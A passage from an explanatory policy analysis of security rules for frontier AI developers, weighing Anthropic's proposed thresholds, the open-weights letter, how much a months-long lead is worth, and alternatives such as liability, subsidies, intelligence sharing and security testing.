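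Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt most start-ups, but also a company that spent $900 million a year on research and had nothing to sell yet, even if it held a model worth stealing. Regulators could cover such companies by adding a threshold based on what a model can do, as Anthropic suggests doing later.

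The drawbacks seem acceptable for compulsory security requirements that apply to a handful of developers and are strictest for the staff with the most access to model weights. Requiring full KYC checks on every customer of an ordinary chatbot is much harder to justify.

### How much a lead of months is worth

A government has less reason to make a developer spend years protecting a model if a comparable one will soon be free to download. Fist and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the best American ones, a slightly longer lag than the UK institute estimated for hacking tasks.

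Supporters of open weights go further and argue that secrecy can make AI less safe. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the industry's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, including the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the cloud providers Amazon and CoreWeave, and the browser maker Mozilla. The signatories argued that intruders can breach closed models too, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also argued that if many people can study a model, they can find and repair its weaknesses.

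In the letter, the signatories opposed restrictions on open models but did not reject security duties for developers that keep their weights closed. OpenAI and Google later signed it, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter and said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. It could do this without publishing them, so outsiders would learn little about the danger by counting the good models available to download. He also doubts that wide access always helps defenders, because someone with a capable model might design a biological weapon faster than others could produce a vaccine.

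Defenders can also use eight months to prepare. Fist and colleagues wrote that Chinese organisations would probably be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare for the attacks such a model might make possible. If a state had stolen Mythos at its launch in April, defenders would have lost all eight months.

The length of the lead also depends partly on the rules. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping hostile distillation would add about seven months to it. They think all their measures together, including tighter chip controls and protection for weights, could extend the lead to more than two years. The seven-month figure is uncertain, and the delays linked to better safeguards so far are all either much shorter or of unknown length.

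A rough calculation shows that the case for a rule is stronger when the lead is longer. Suppose a state has a 30% chance each year of stealing the best model, and each theft wipes out an eight-month lead. The expected loss is 2.4 months a year. A rule that halves the chance of theft saves 1.2 months a year, so it protects the lead only if it slows research by less than 10%. If the lead is three months, the rule saves less than half a month a year and must slow research by less than 4%.

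These numbers are invented and leave out the harm a thief could do with the model, but they illustrate why a short lead weakens the argument for burdensome rules more than the argument for light ones. An upload limit that barely affects researchers could be worthwhile even for a three-month lead, while full SL5 isolation might not be if its only purpose were to maintain the lead.

### Alternatives to a mandate

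**Liability.** Courts could make developers pay for harm caused by their poor security. This would let each company choose its own methods, but a victim would have to know that a theft had happened and show that the stolen model caused the harm. Foreign intelligence services try to prevent both. Gekker and colleagues suggest clearer liability rules, or legal protection for companies that can prove they follow best practice. Anthropic opposes giving companies immunity from state law just because they comply with federal rules. Such immunity could encourage companies to do only the legal minimum, even after attackers had learned to get past it.

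**Public money.** If most of the benefit goes to the public, the public could pay part of the cost. Gekker and colleagues suggest subsidies, tax incentives and government contracts that depend on verified security. They think the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already protect nuclear secrets, would be a good place to start building secure computing sites. Taxpayers might object to helping very rich companies, and a project that takes five years or more could lose its funding after an election. But developers will probably need public help to reach SL5 whether or not it becomes compulsory.

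Banks, energy companies and hospitals already have organisations through which members warn one another about attacks. Gekker and colleagues propose one for AI that would include government agencies. Fist and colleagues want the FBI, NSA and CIA to help developers find spies and feed those spies false information. Developers could act on such warnings much sooner than Congress could pass a law. However, agencies can share their best intelligence only with people who have security clearances, and companies may ignore the warnings they receive.

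Intelligence agencies could test developers' security through attack exercises like those Nevo proposed. If the tests are voluntary, the developers with the weakest security have the most reason to refuse. Publishing the names of those that refuse would put some pressure on them, but compulsory tests would be better. Developers would still be free to choose how to fix the weaknesses the tests find.

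The government could try to deter AI theft by threatening sanctions or other penalties. Gekker and colleagues observe that American agencies usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but have more difficulty proving it publicly. A threat is therefore easiest to carry out against a company whose accounts and payments left a record. It does little to deter an intelligence service that expects nobody to notice the theft.

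A developer that never sells access to its strongest models gives distillers no answers to collect and needs fewer connections between the weights and the outside world. But employees or intruders can still copy the weights. Anthropic's warning that a model safe to deploy "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied" also applies to a model that the developer has decided not to deploy. Fist and colleagues expect internal models and research to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. A security duty that began only when a model went on sale would leave out the models that a state would most like to steal.
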